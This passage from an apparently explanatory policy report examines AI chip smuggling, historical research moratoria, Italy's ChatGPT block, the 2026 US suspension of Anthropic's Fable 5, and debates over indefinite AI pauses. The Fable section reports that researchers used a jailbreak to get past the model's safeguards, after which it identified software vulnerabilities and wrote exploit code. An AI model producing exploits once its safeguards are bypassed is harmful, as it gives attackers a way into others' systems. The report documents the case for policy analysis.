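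The next case was more than ten times as large. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described an alleged scheme in which a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer, and one of its co-founders is among the accused. Prosecutors allege that the three men deceived Super Micro's compliance staff. A broker has since pleaded guilty, while the co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company over another $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's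 *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*.

At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the computing power in Epoch AI's central estimate would be worth about $12 billion. The $50 million seizure is less than half a percent of that. Prosecutions may still deter people, since a few large operations seem to supply most of the chips and each one has a lot to lose.

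Nvidia played down chip smuggling for years. In October 2026, after a report that banned chips were running in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, the company still called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. This was his first acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

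In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. His admission about smuggling is good evidence that it happens, because it was against his company's interest. He didn't estimate how much smuggling there is, so the statement doesn't help us choose between Epoch AI's low and high figures.

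### Could smuggled chips train a frontier model?

The total is large enough for a training run, but the chips in a run must work closely together, and smugglers mostly sell small lots. Chinese dealers have described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to complete one run, assuming each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

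| Chips in one cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a large dealer's order) | 2 weeks | 4 years | 20 years |
| 20,000 | 1–2 days | 5 months | 2 years |
| 141,000 (the whole alleged Super Micro scheme) | 5 hours | 3 weeks | 3–4 months |

A typical black-market purchase could therefore support experiments, further training of an existing model, or a small new model, but it could not produce a frontier model in a useful time. But someone who gathered 20,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in five months. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. The chips in the Super Micro case could have matched Grok 4's training run, but only if one buyer had received them all and put them in one place. Grunewald notes that servers worth $2.5 billion need more than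 100 megawatts of power, so a single site would be large and conspicuous.

Leading developers may already be using some of these chips. In November 2026 researchers found signs of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). A developer could have rented the chips abroad, so these signs do not show where the chips were. Grunewald also describes Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

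### A criminal market or a hidden state project

A training pause would leave existing chips in place, so anyone who already had enough chips could break the pause without smuggling any. The Chinese chip trade is therefore a better guide to a limit on chip supply than to a limit on training.

Criminal markets work best when many customers each want a small amount and will pay for it at once. Under a pause, those customers could include people who want to train modest models above the limit or remove the safeguards from an existing one. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, 2,000 chips could exceed it within weeks. If rivals had stopped, even a slightly better model would be worth a lot, so demand for illegally rented chips might be inelastic. In that case, stricter enforcement would raise prices by more than it reduced sales, and anyone renting out chips illegally would earn more revenue.

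A secret training run for a frontier model would be a poor criminal business. It would take a great deal of money before it earned any, and many skilled employees would know about it. To earn the money back, the developer would have to sell access to a model whose abilities might reveal the violation. The developer could claim that better algorithms had allowed it to train the model within the limit, which would be hard to disprove while algorithms improve so fast. But an employee who knew the claim was false might have good reason to expose it, and the company could lose everything.

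A government has fewer of these problems. It doesn't need customers, it can punish employees who talk, and it can supply land and electricity without asking what they are for. It could use the model for intelligence, weapons or further AI research without ever releasing it. A hidden state project is therefore the more likely violation for frontier training, while a criminal market is more likely for smaller work. The Soviet laboratories didn't need nearly as much power as an AI data centre does, so a secret AI project might be harder to hide, especially if a treaty had strong verification rules.

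Black markets and secret programmes can overlap, because a state can buy from criminals. In the Californian case, the FBI alleges that the accused sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. Even if a court agrees, that wouldn't prove that China has a secret frontier project, since governments want AI chips for many purposes.

The risk of a hidden state project depends on which countries the pause covers. If it covered only American companies, China could keep training openly and would have no reason to hide its work unless it also agreed to stop. If both countries agreed to stop but neither could check whether the other was keeping its promise, officials on both sides could justify a secret programme the way Alibek did.

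## How research moratoria began, worked and ended

In 1974, a group of American biologists publicly asked colleagues worldwide to stop some of their experiments, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. That halt and later ones in biology resemble a pause in AI training more closely than bans on alcohol or fertiliser do, because they stopped people from developing something new and left existing products alone.

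### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and so into people. Berg consulted other scientists, could not rule this out, and postponed the riskiest part of the work.

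By 1973 the technique had become much easier, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues for one day in April 1974. In July they published an open letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to the DNA of another virus or to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can exchange. They asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA.

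No law or funding rule backed the letter. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", but that claim can only cover open research. Soviet weapons scientists later engineered germs to resist antibiotics, and if they had started during the moratorium, outsiders would not have known. Commercial preparations also continued, with Stanford applying for a patent on the basic method in November 1974.

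The letter called for an international meeting early in 1975, so scientists had a task and a date from the start of the halt. Three panels prepared reports, although the animal virus panel arrived without a draft and had to write it the night before the meeting opened. In February about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the last day most of them agreed to end the seven-month moratorium and resume work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk, while still putting off the most dangerous ones.

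The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued full guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit, and three levels of biological protection. For the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. No such strain existed when Berg's group wrote its letter, but a team in Alabama bred one after Asilomar. NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of this research and could stop paying.

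The argument continued after the research resumed. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, describes half a decade of angry hearings, draft laws and lawsuits. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed its rules. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can stop and restart research in an orderly way, but poor evidence that stopping prevents harm, because the feared accidents would probably never have happened. The guidelines remained long after the fear had faded, and NIH proposed to replace them only in August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

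### Bird flu: sixty days that became a year

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the two journals publishing the work to leave out the details.

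On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets, but they would continue testing viruses found in nature. They wanted time to explain the research and to let governments and international bodies discuss it. The signatories included the leaders of most laboratories that could do such experiments, so they could stop nearly the whole field without a law.

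The discussion took much longer than 60 days. The World Health Organization held a meeting in February and recommended a longer pause. In March the American board changed its mind about the two papers, and both had appeared in full by June. The pause therefore delayed follow-up work but did not keep the methods secret. It continued because several governments had still not decided on safety conditions. The researchers ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, but only for countries that had made those decisions. Work in the United States, or with American money, had to wait another month for the government to publish its funding criteria.

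### The norm that He Jiankui ignored

A voluntary halt restrains only people who choose to join it or who care what its supporters think of them. For example, when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks in 2026, no rival had to do the same. The flu researchers' halt could cover most of their field because the field was small. Human embryo editing was harder to halt because the tools were cheap and fertility clinics worldwide had most of the necessary skills.

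In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. China's guidelines for fertility clinics forbade it but set no criminal penalty. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none stopped him.

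China took enforcement action only after the gene-edited babies were born. A court found that members of He Jiankui's team had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

The norm may still have restrained nearly everyone else, because many people could have done the same and did not. But a single violation can be enough to do serious damage. Suppose each capable laboratory has a 1% chance of ignoring a norm, independently of the others. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one ignores it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A norm without enforcement is therefore much safer in a field where only a few groups can break it.

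He also claimed to be acting ethically. He published his own ethical principles and cited a 2017 report by the American academies of science and medicine that listed conditions under which a trial might be acceptable. Hardly anyone else thought he had met those conditions. But applying them required judgement, and nobody had the job of deciding whether a trial met them before a researcher went ahead.

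### Stem cells: what a funding limit did to research

Funding agencies can enforce a halt by refusing to fund the research. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. Researchers could still make new lines with private or state money, but laboratories had to keep that work separate from federally funded work. The policy had no end date or exit criteria. President Barack Obama lifted it in March 2009.

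In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the policy's effect through citations. New papers usually cite the discoveries they build on, so citations to a field's founding papers roughly measure later research. The economists used the difference-in-differences method to compare American embryonic stem cell research with the work of foreign scientists and with other areas of biology. They estimated that the American research fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards although the policy was still in force.

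The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners. Elite universities could find other money. A Harvard laboratory, for instance, made 17 new cell lines with private funds and began to share them in 2004. Foreign partners had their own funding and cells. The restriction therefore changed who did the research and where, and it was probably hardest on scientists at universities with neither rich donors nor connections abroad.

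The size of the shortfall is less certain than it looks, because the comparison group includes foreign scientists, who may have gained from the policy. Suppose the policy cut American output from 100 papers to 80 and raised foreign output from 100 to 125. American output would then be 80/125, or 64%, of the foreign level, which looks like a shortfall of 36% although the true loss was 20%. If foreign scientists instead suffered from having fewer American results to build on, the comparison would understate the loss.

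NIH has since imposed a similar limit. In January 2026 it stopped reviewing new stem-cell lines while it assessed alternatives, but let researchers keep using lines already approved, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes.

### The first gain-of-function halt, 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories reported a series of accidents with anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported the halt as a successor to the H5N1 pause. The government also asked researchers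 with existing funding to stop these experiments voluntarily. It promised to lift the halt once it adopted a new policy, but gave no date.

NIH halted 21 projects, some of which had little to do with making a pandemic virus. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists who want to test a drug or vaccine need either altered mice or a virus adapted to ordinary ones. Adapting the virus to make mice ill makes it more harmful in a mammal, so the halt's wording covered this work. NIH let ten of the 21 projects resume before the halt ended, five on MERS and five on influenza. Some of those exemptions may reflect an urgent need for the results more than a low risk.

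During the halt, the government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for a risk-benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages, and an advisory board then held public meetings. In May 2016, 19 months into the halt, the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra review. Officials took another 19 months to turn this advice into a working procedure. On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the halt, and the health department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them.

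The halt ended as the government had promised, with a policy in place. But it lasted over three years, about half of that after the experts had given their advice.

### The 2025 order and its deadlines

The second American halt on gain-of-function research began on 5 May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 halt had covered three kinds of virus. It applied to experiments that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and that "could result in significant societal consequences". Federally funded work of this kind had to stop at least until the government completed a new policy, which was due by 2 September. Violators could lose federal funding for up to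 five years. Privately funded research could continue for the time being.

Rules written in 2024 had been due to take effect the next day, but the order told officials to revise or replace them. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime to research that the 2024 rules would have covered.

In June, NIH told institutions to search their own projects for dangerous work within 12 days (*Implementation Update*, 2025). It refused to consider exceptions, which had allowed ten projects to proceed during the earlier halt. The studies it suspended included some on tuberculosis that had already passed a safety review. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, objected that "not all work on pathogens involves making them stronger". In July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025)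 protested on behalf of 40 organisations against the suspension of dozens of grants.

The White House missed its September deadline, and a critic told Reason (2025) that there was no practical excuse. The new policy, the United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 321 days late. It turns part of the moratorium into a ban by forbidding federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. For "potential" cases, a new independent body must first advise that the project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. That definition still depends on whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause more confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The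 microbiologists' society told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should spend money on safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful work.

The condition for ending the halt also changed. The 2025 order required only that the policy be completed, but once it was, researchers also had to wait for each agency to issue its own guidance and for the government to set up the review body. NIH promised in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to lift the suspension once both were in place. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance, until mid-January 2027. In mid-November Harvard Medical School still listed the flagged projects as paused and NIH's guidance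 as pending. The suspension had by then lasted eighteen months, although officials had expected it to last about four.

### Which halts ended in an orderly way

| Halt | Stated end | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge or containment; meeting in early 1975 | 7 months | Scientists agreed on interim rules |
| Stem-cell funding, 2001 | None | 7 years 7 months | A new president lifted it |
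| H5N1, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | Researchers resumed country by country |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | A new policy, no date | 3 years 2 months | Government began case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | A new policy within 120 days | Over 18 months | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |

Setting an end date did little to make a pause end on time. The H5N1 pause lasted six times as long as announced, and the 2025 suspension has already lasted more than four times as long as announced. Both dates were guesses about how quickly officials would finish something, and delays hurt the researchers, not the officials. In 1974, the people who had stopped their own work also had to decide how to restart it, which gave them a strong reason to finish on time and perhaps a reason to be lenient with themselves.

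The moratoria set different kinds of conditions for ending. Berg's letter asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. This condition was vague, but it concerned the danger itself, and a meeting was already planned where people could decide whether it had been met. The 2015 statement on embryo editing also set safety conditions but didn't assign anyone to judge whether they were met, and He Jiankui decided that for himself. Both gain-of-function halts were to end when the government adopted a policy, which anyone can check. But a government can adopt a policy without learning anything about the risk, or still not have one long after the risk is understood.

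Interim rules seem to have mattered a good deal. If the scientists at Asilomar had waited for the NIH guidelines, their moratorium would have lasted two years instead of seven months. In 2025, the White House could have used the 2024 rules as interim rules and suspended only the few experiments that worried it most. But interim rules are untested, and the Asilomar rules turned out well partly because recombinant DNA was less dangerous than people had feared.

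Narrow wording also helped because it gave fewer people a reason to fight the halt, but it did not guarantee a quick end. The H5N1 pause covered only a few experiments and still ran longer than planned. The 2014 halt was far narrower than the 2025 one but has so far lasted longer.

Five halts are too few to establish which of these features mattered most, because the features occurred together. The recombinant DNA moratorium was voluntary and narrow, had a meeting planned from the start, and affected a young field with few laboratories and almost no commercial money. Any of these could explain why it was short. A quick end is also not always good. If an experiment could start a pandemic, a three-year delay may be worth accepting. Nobody has measured how much danger any of these halts averted.

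The famous cases may also be unrepresentative. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember failures of arms control and overlook technologies that nobody built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began, for example. People may overlook research halts in the same way. Berg postponed his own experiment in 1971 without a letter or conference, and few people would know that he had stopped if he had done nothing more.

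## Early reversal and indefinite extension

Most of the biologists' moratoria lasted longer than planned, but governments also end halts too early. In an early reversal, a government drops a halt before it has met its purpose, without having learned that the purpose was mistaken. In an indefinite extension, a temporary halt continues after it has met its purpose, or because nobody can establish whether it has. Ending a halt quickly is therefore not always a failure. Sri Lanka dropped its fertiliser ban within seven months, and should have dropped it sooner. A long halt is not a failure either if the danger remains.

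### Why governments give up, and why they don't

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The people a halt hurts usually know who they are and what they have lost, while those it protects rarely lobby for it to continue because they can't point to an accident it prevented.

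A weak legal basis makes early reversal more likely, because officials who expect to lose in court have a reason to settle. Prohibition, by contrast, was hard to end because it was in the Constitution, and repeal needed the approval of three-quarters of the states. Early reversal is also more likely when people suspect that the government has a hidden motive, because politicians then lose little by ending the halt.

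Bans are often extended indefinitely because officials fear being blamed for any harm that follows lifting them. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first insulin made with recombinant DNA, recalled that his team was ready to approve it in 1982 after four months, but that his supervisor refused to sign because such a quick approval would look terrible if anything went wrong.

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 100, and otherwise brings a benefit worth 5. Approving it is right, since the expected benefit is about 5 and the expected harm is 1. But suppose the official deciding would get 100 units of blame for a disaster and only half a unit for withholding something safe. Approval then carries an expected blame of 1 and refusal about 0.5, so the official does better by refusing. Clear exit criteria protect officials from bearing the risk of approval personally,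 because they can say that the product passed the agreed test.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order forbidding OpenAI to process Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on that data, did not check users' ages and had recently leaked some users' conversation titles and payment details. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Within days Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate.

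The authority published its conditions on 12 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask users their age. The company met enough of these conditions to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April. The halt achieved these narrow aims, but the authority had not settled the largest question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data at all. It continued to investigate that after ChatGPT returned.

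*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, measured how the block affected programmers who had relied on ChatGPT. It compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, which hides a user's location. The economists concluded that people had lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT.

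The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users. It finds that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier 50% figure therefore seems to depend on the sample and the way of counting output. Neither version shows lasting damage. However, programmers could still use GitHub's assistant, Copilot, and the block was too short to show what they would have done without ChatGPT for a year.

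Investors seem to have expected worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), by Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin and colleagues, ranked Italian companies by how much of their work generative AI could affect. During the block, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 9% less than those in the others, and the gap was larger for small and young companies.

That is a large loss for one month without a four-month-old chatbot. Investors may have feared that Italy would later restrict AI much more tightly. The figure would also include the effect of anything else that hurt the same kinds of companies that month. But even if the block caused only part of the loss, shareholders had a strong reason to want the block lifted.

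### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos was available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department forbidding access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those on its own staff. In response, the company withdrew both models for everyone.

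According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter required a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models were a problem. The letter therefore set no end date and no criteria for lifting the requirement.

What is publicly known about the reason for the order comes mostly from Anthropic. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the exploit.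 If those findings are right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends private letters requiring a licence for sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners. The article adds that some people suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to question what Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) calls a "significant new application" of export controls.

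The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it removed all remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. DW lists a third commitment, to detect and address security risks proactively. The department kept the right to bring the licence back.

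Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter blocks harmless coding requests more often too, and it sends every blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Outsiders can't tell whether this was an early reversal, because the government never published its purpose. If it wanted to close one loophole, it succeeded. But if it wanted to keep a powerful hacking tool from foreign intelligence services, it gave up after 18 days, with the underlying model unchanged and only a filter and some promises as protection.

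For customers, the loss was small. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 GitHub programmers who had used Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. The study measured how many pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) they opened and what share were accepted within seven days. The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available than during the suspension, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

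The acceptance rate was already about 93%, and most programmers were accepting their own changes, so it could hardly have shown a large benefit from Fable. The number of pull requests could change more, but it doesn't measure how hard or valuable the work was. Three days is also too short for anyone to come to depend on a model. Atlantic Council fellow Yasmine Abdillahi makes the same point about institutions, few of which had built anything on Fable or Mythos. Suspending a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year could have very different effects.

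So ordinary users' losses probably don't explain why the order ended so fast. The heaviest losses fell on one company, an extreme case of Olson's small group with a lot at stake. It was worth nearly a trillion dollars, was preparing to go public, and had the lawyers and contacts to negotiate.

### Did the order send customers to Chinese models?

Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the order did lasting harm. They write that it made users worldwide lose trust in American AI, that this trust will be hard to rebuild, and that the order led governments and businesses to look for alternatives, especially Chinese models that anyone can download. Their evidence includes Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after Fable disappeared.

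Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026) reported on 14 June that Z.ai had opened the model to a first group of test users a couple of days earlier. At most, the order affected the launch date and the advertising. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* calls the Saturday launch unusual and interprets it as opportunistic marketing, aimed at anger over Anthropic's hidden safeguards against AI researchers more than at the order.

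Customers could still have switched because of the order. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) counted the traffic on OpenRouter in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

| Week in June | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15, Fable for three days | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22, no Fable | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
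| 23–29, no Fable | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The article's figures suggest a milder shift than its conclusion that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% from the second week to the fourth, but stayed above the 4.6 trillion tokens of the week before Fable came out. GLM's starting share can't have been zero, because an older version was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. GLM also gained more than Anthropic lost, so it must have taken customers from other developers that the order didn't apply to.

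A good, cheap new model would have gained customers anyway. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that GLM-5.2 led the main independent ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. A million output tokens cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Fable, according to Fortune (2026). American companies had also been moving to Chinese models for months. Quartz (2026) reports that these models had handled more than 30% of the companies' OpenRouter traffic every week since 8 February, four months before the order.

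Fortune reports that this share reached 57% in one week of July, after Fable had returned. Low prices or lost trust could explain this, and lost trust would outlast the suspension. Hua's data don't show which explanation is right. In the two weeks after Fable's return, only 27% of the Fable users' pull requests named it, compared with 82% in its first three days. But Anthropic had capped its use on most plans and then begun charging extra for it, and the new filter was sending some coding work to Opus 4.8. The figures also cover only work labelled as Claude's, so they can't show a move to Z.ai.

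A better test would compare foreign customers with American ones. Both lost Fable in June, but only foreign customers had reason to fear that the next order would succeed in singling them out. If they switched to Chinese models faster than Americans with similar budgets did, the order probably reduced trust.

### India's aubergine and Kenya's maize

In October 2009 an Indian government committee approved an aubergine that the seed company Mahyco had developed with Monsanto. It contains a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to the caterpillar that ruins much of the crop. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings in seven cities, many of them heated. On 9 February 2010 he imposed a moratorium until independent studies established the aubergine's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals".

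India's 2010 moratorium on Bt brinjal, a genetically modified eggplant, was still in force fifteen years later. Environment minister Jairam Ramesh had said it would last until safety studies satisfied the public and scientists, but not how anyone would measure the public's satisfaction or who would decide it was sufficient. The studies also became harder to do, because from 2011 developers needed a state government's consent for field trials, and many states refused. Farmers rarely lobbied for the crop because hardly any had grown it.

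Bangladesh approved the same aubergine in 2013. Twenty farmers planted it the following year, and more than 27,000 did by 2018. A randomised trial there found much higher yields and less spending on pesticides. Indian farmers could presumably have had similar gains. Some had evidently heard of these gains, because in 2019 officials found modified aubergines growing illegally in the state of Haryana. The trial doesn't resolve every objection, though. India has many wild and local aubergines that might pick up the gene, and a few seasons of harvests provide little evidence on whether they would.

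In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats fed genetically modified maize developed large tumours. That single experiment led Kenya's cabinet to ban imports of modified food in November until there was enough evidence that it was safe. The European Food Safety Authority rejected the study that same month, and the journal retracted it a year later. The study had used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway.

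Kenya's ban on genetically modified food remained in place for almost nine years after its main evidence fell away. The country had a biosafety authority that could have judged each product separately, but no minister had much to gain from allowing the food in. President William Ruto's new cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, during the worst drought in 40 years, when everyone could see the harm of turning food away. Opponents went to court. Judges dismissed some of the cases, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal again suspended imports and planting while it considered the matter. Officials who end a long halt therefore have to defend that decision as if it were a new policy.

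### Could an AI pause become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warns supporters of an AI pause that societies can hold back a valuable technology for decades, as many have done with nuclear power and genetic engineering. Once a pause is in place, cautious voters and officials may never agree that AI is safe enough, because nobody can prove that a future system will do no harm.

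Barnett also thinks that maintaining such a pause would require more and more control, because governments would have to watch ever smaller users as algorithms and chips improve. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall about 60-million-fold in ten years, to a run that one H100 chip could finish in less than a minute. Progress would surely slow under a long pause, but even at a quarter of the speed, a hundred such chips could exceed the lowered limit after ten years with a run of less than four days. Barnett fears that only something close to a world government with intrusive surveillance could enforce such a pause. During the pause, people would also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

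Let r be the amount by which a pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe, q the chance that the pause never ends, and d the harm of a permanent pause as a fraction of the harm of the catastrophe. The pause is worth the risk if r is greater than q × d. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The pause is worth the risk if d is 0.2, because q × d is then 2 percentage points, but not if d is 0.8, because q × d is then 8 percentage points.

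Some people would welcome a very long halt because they think d is small and r is large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time in March 2023 that a moratorium on large training runs should be "indefinite and worldwide", because he expects a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. On that view, the outcome Barnett describes would be a success. People who care mainly about the very long future might disagree with Yudkowsky about d, because a civilisation that never develops advanced AI might lose most of its potential.

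Katja Grace doubts that anyone would forget such a useful technology, which implies that q is small. Modified aubergines would have made some farmers better off, but advanced AI could be worth trillions of dollars and decide wars. With each year of a pause, governments and companies would have more to gain by ending it. The enforcement problem also supports Grace's view. If a lasting pause needs more control than any government has, it will probably collapse before it becomes permanent.

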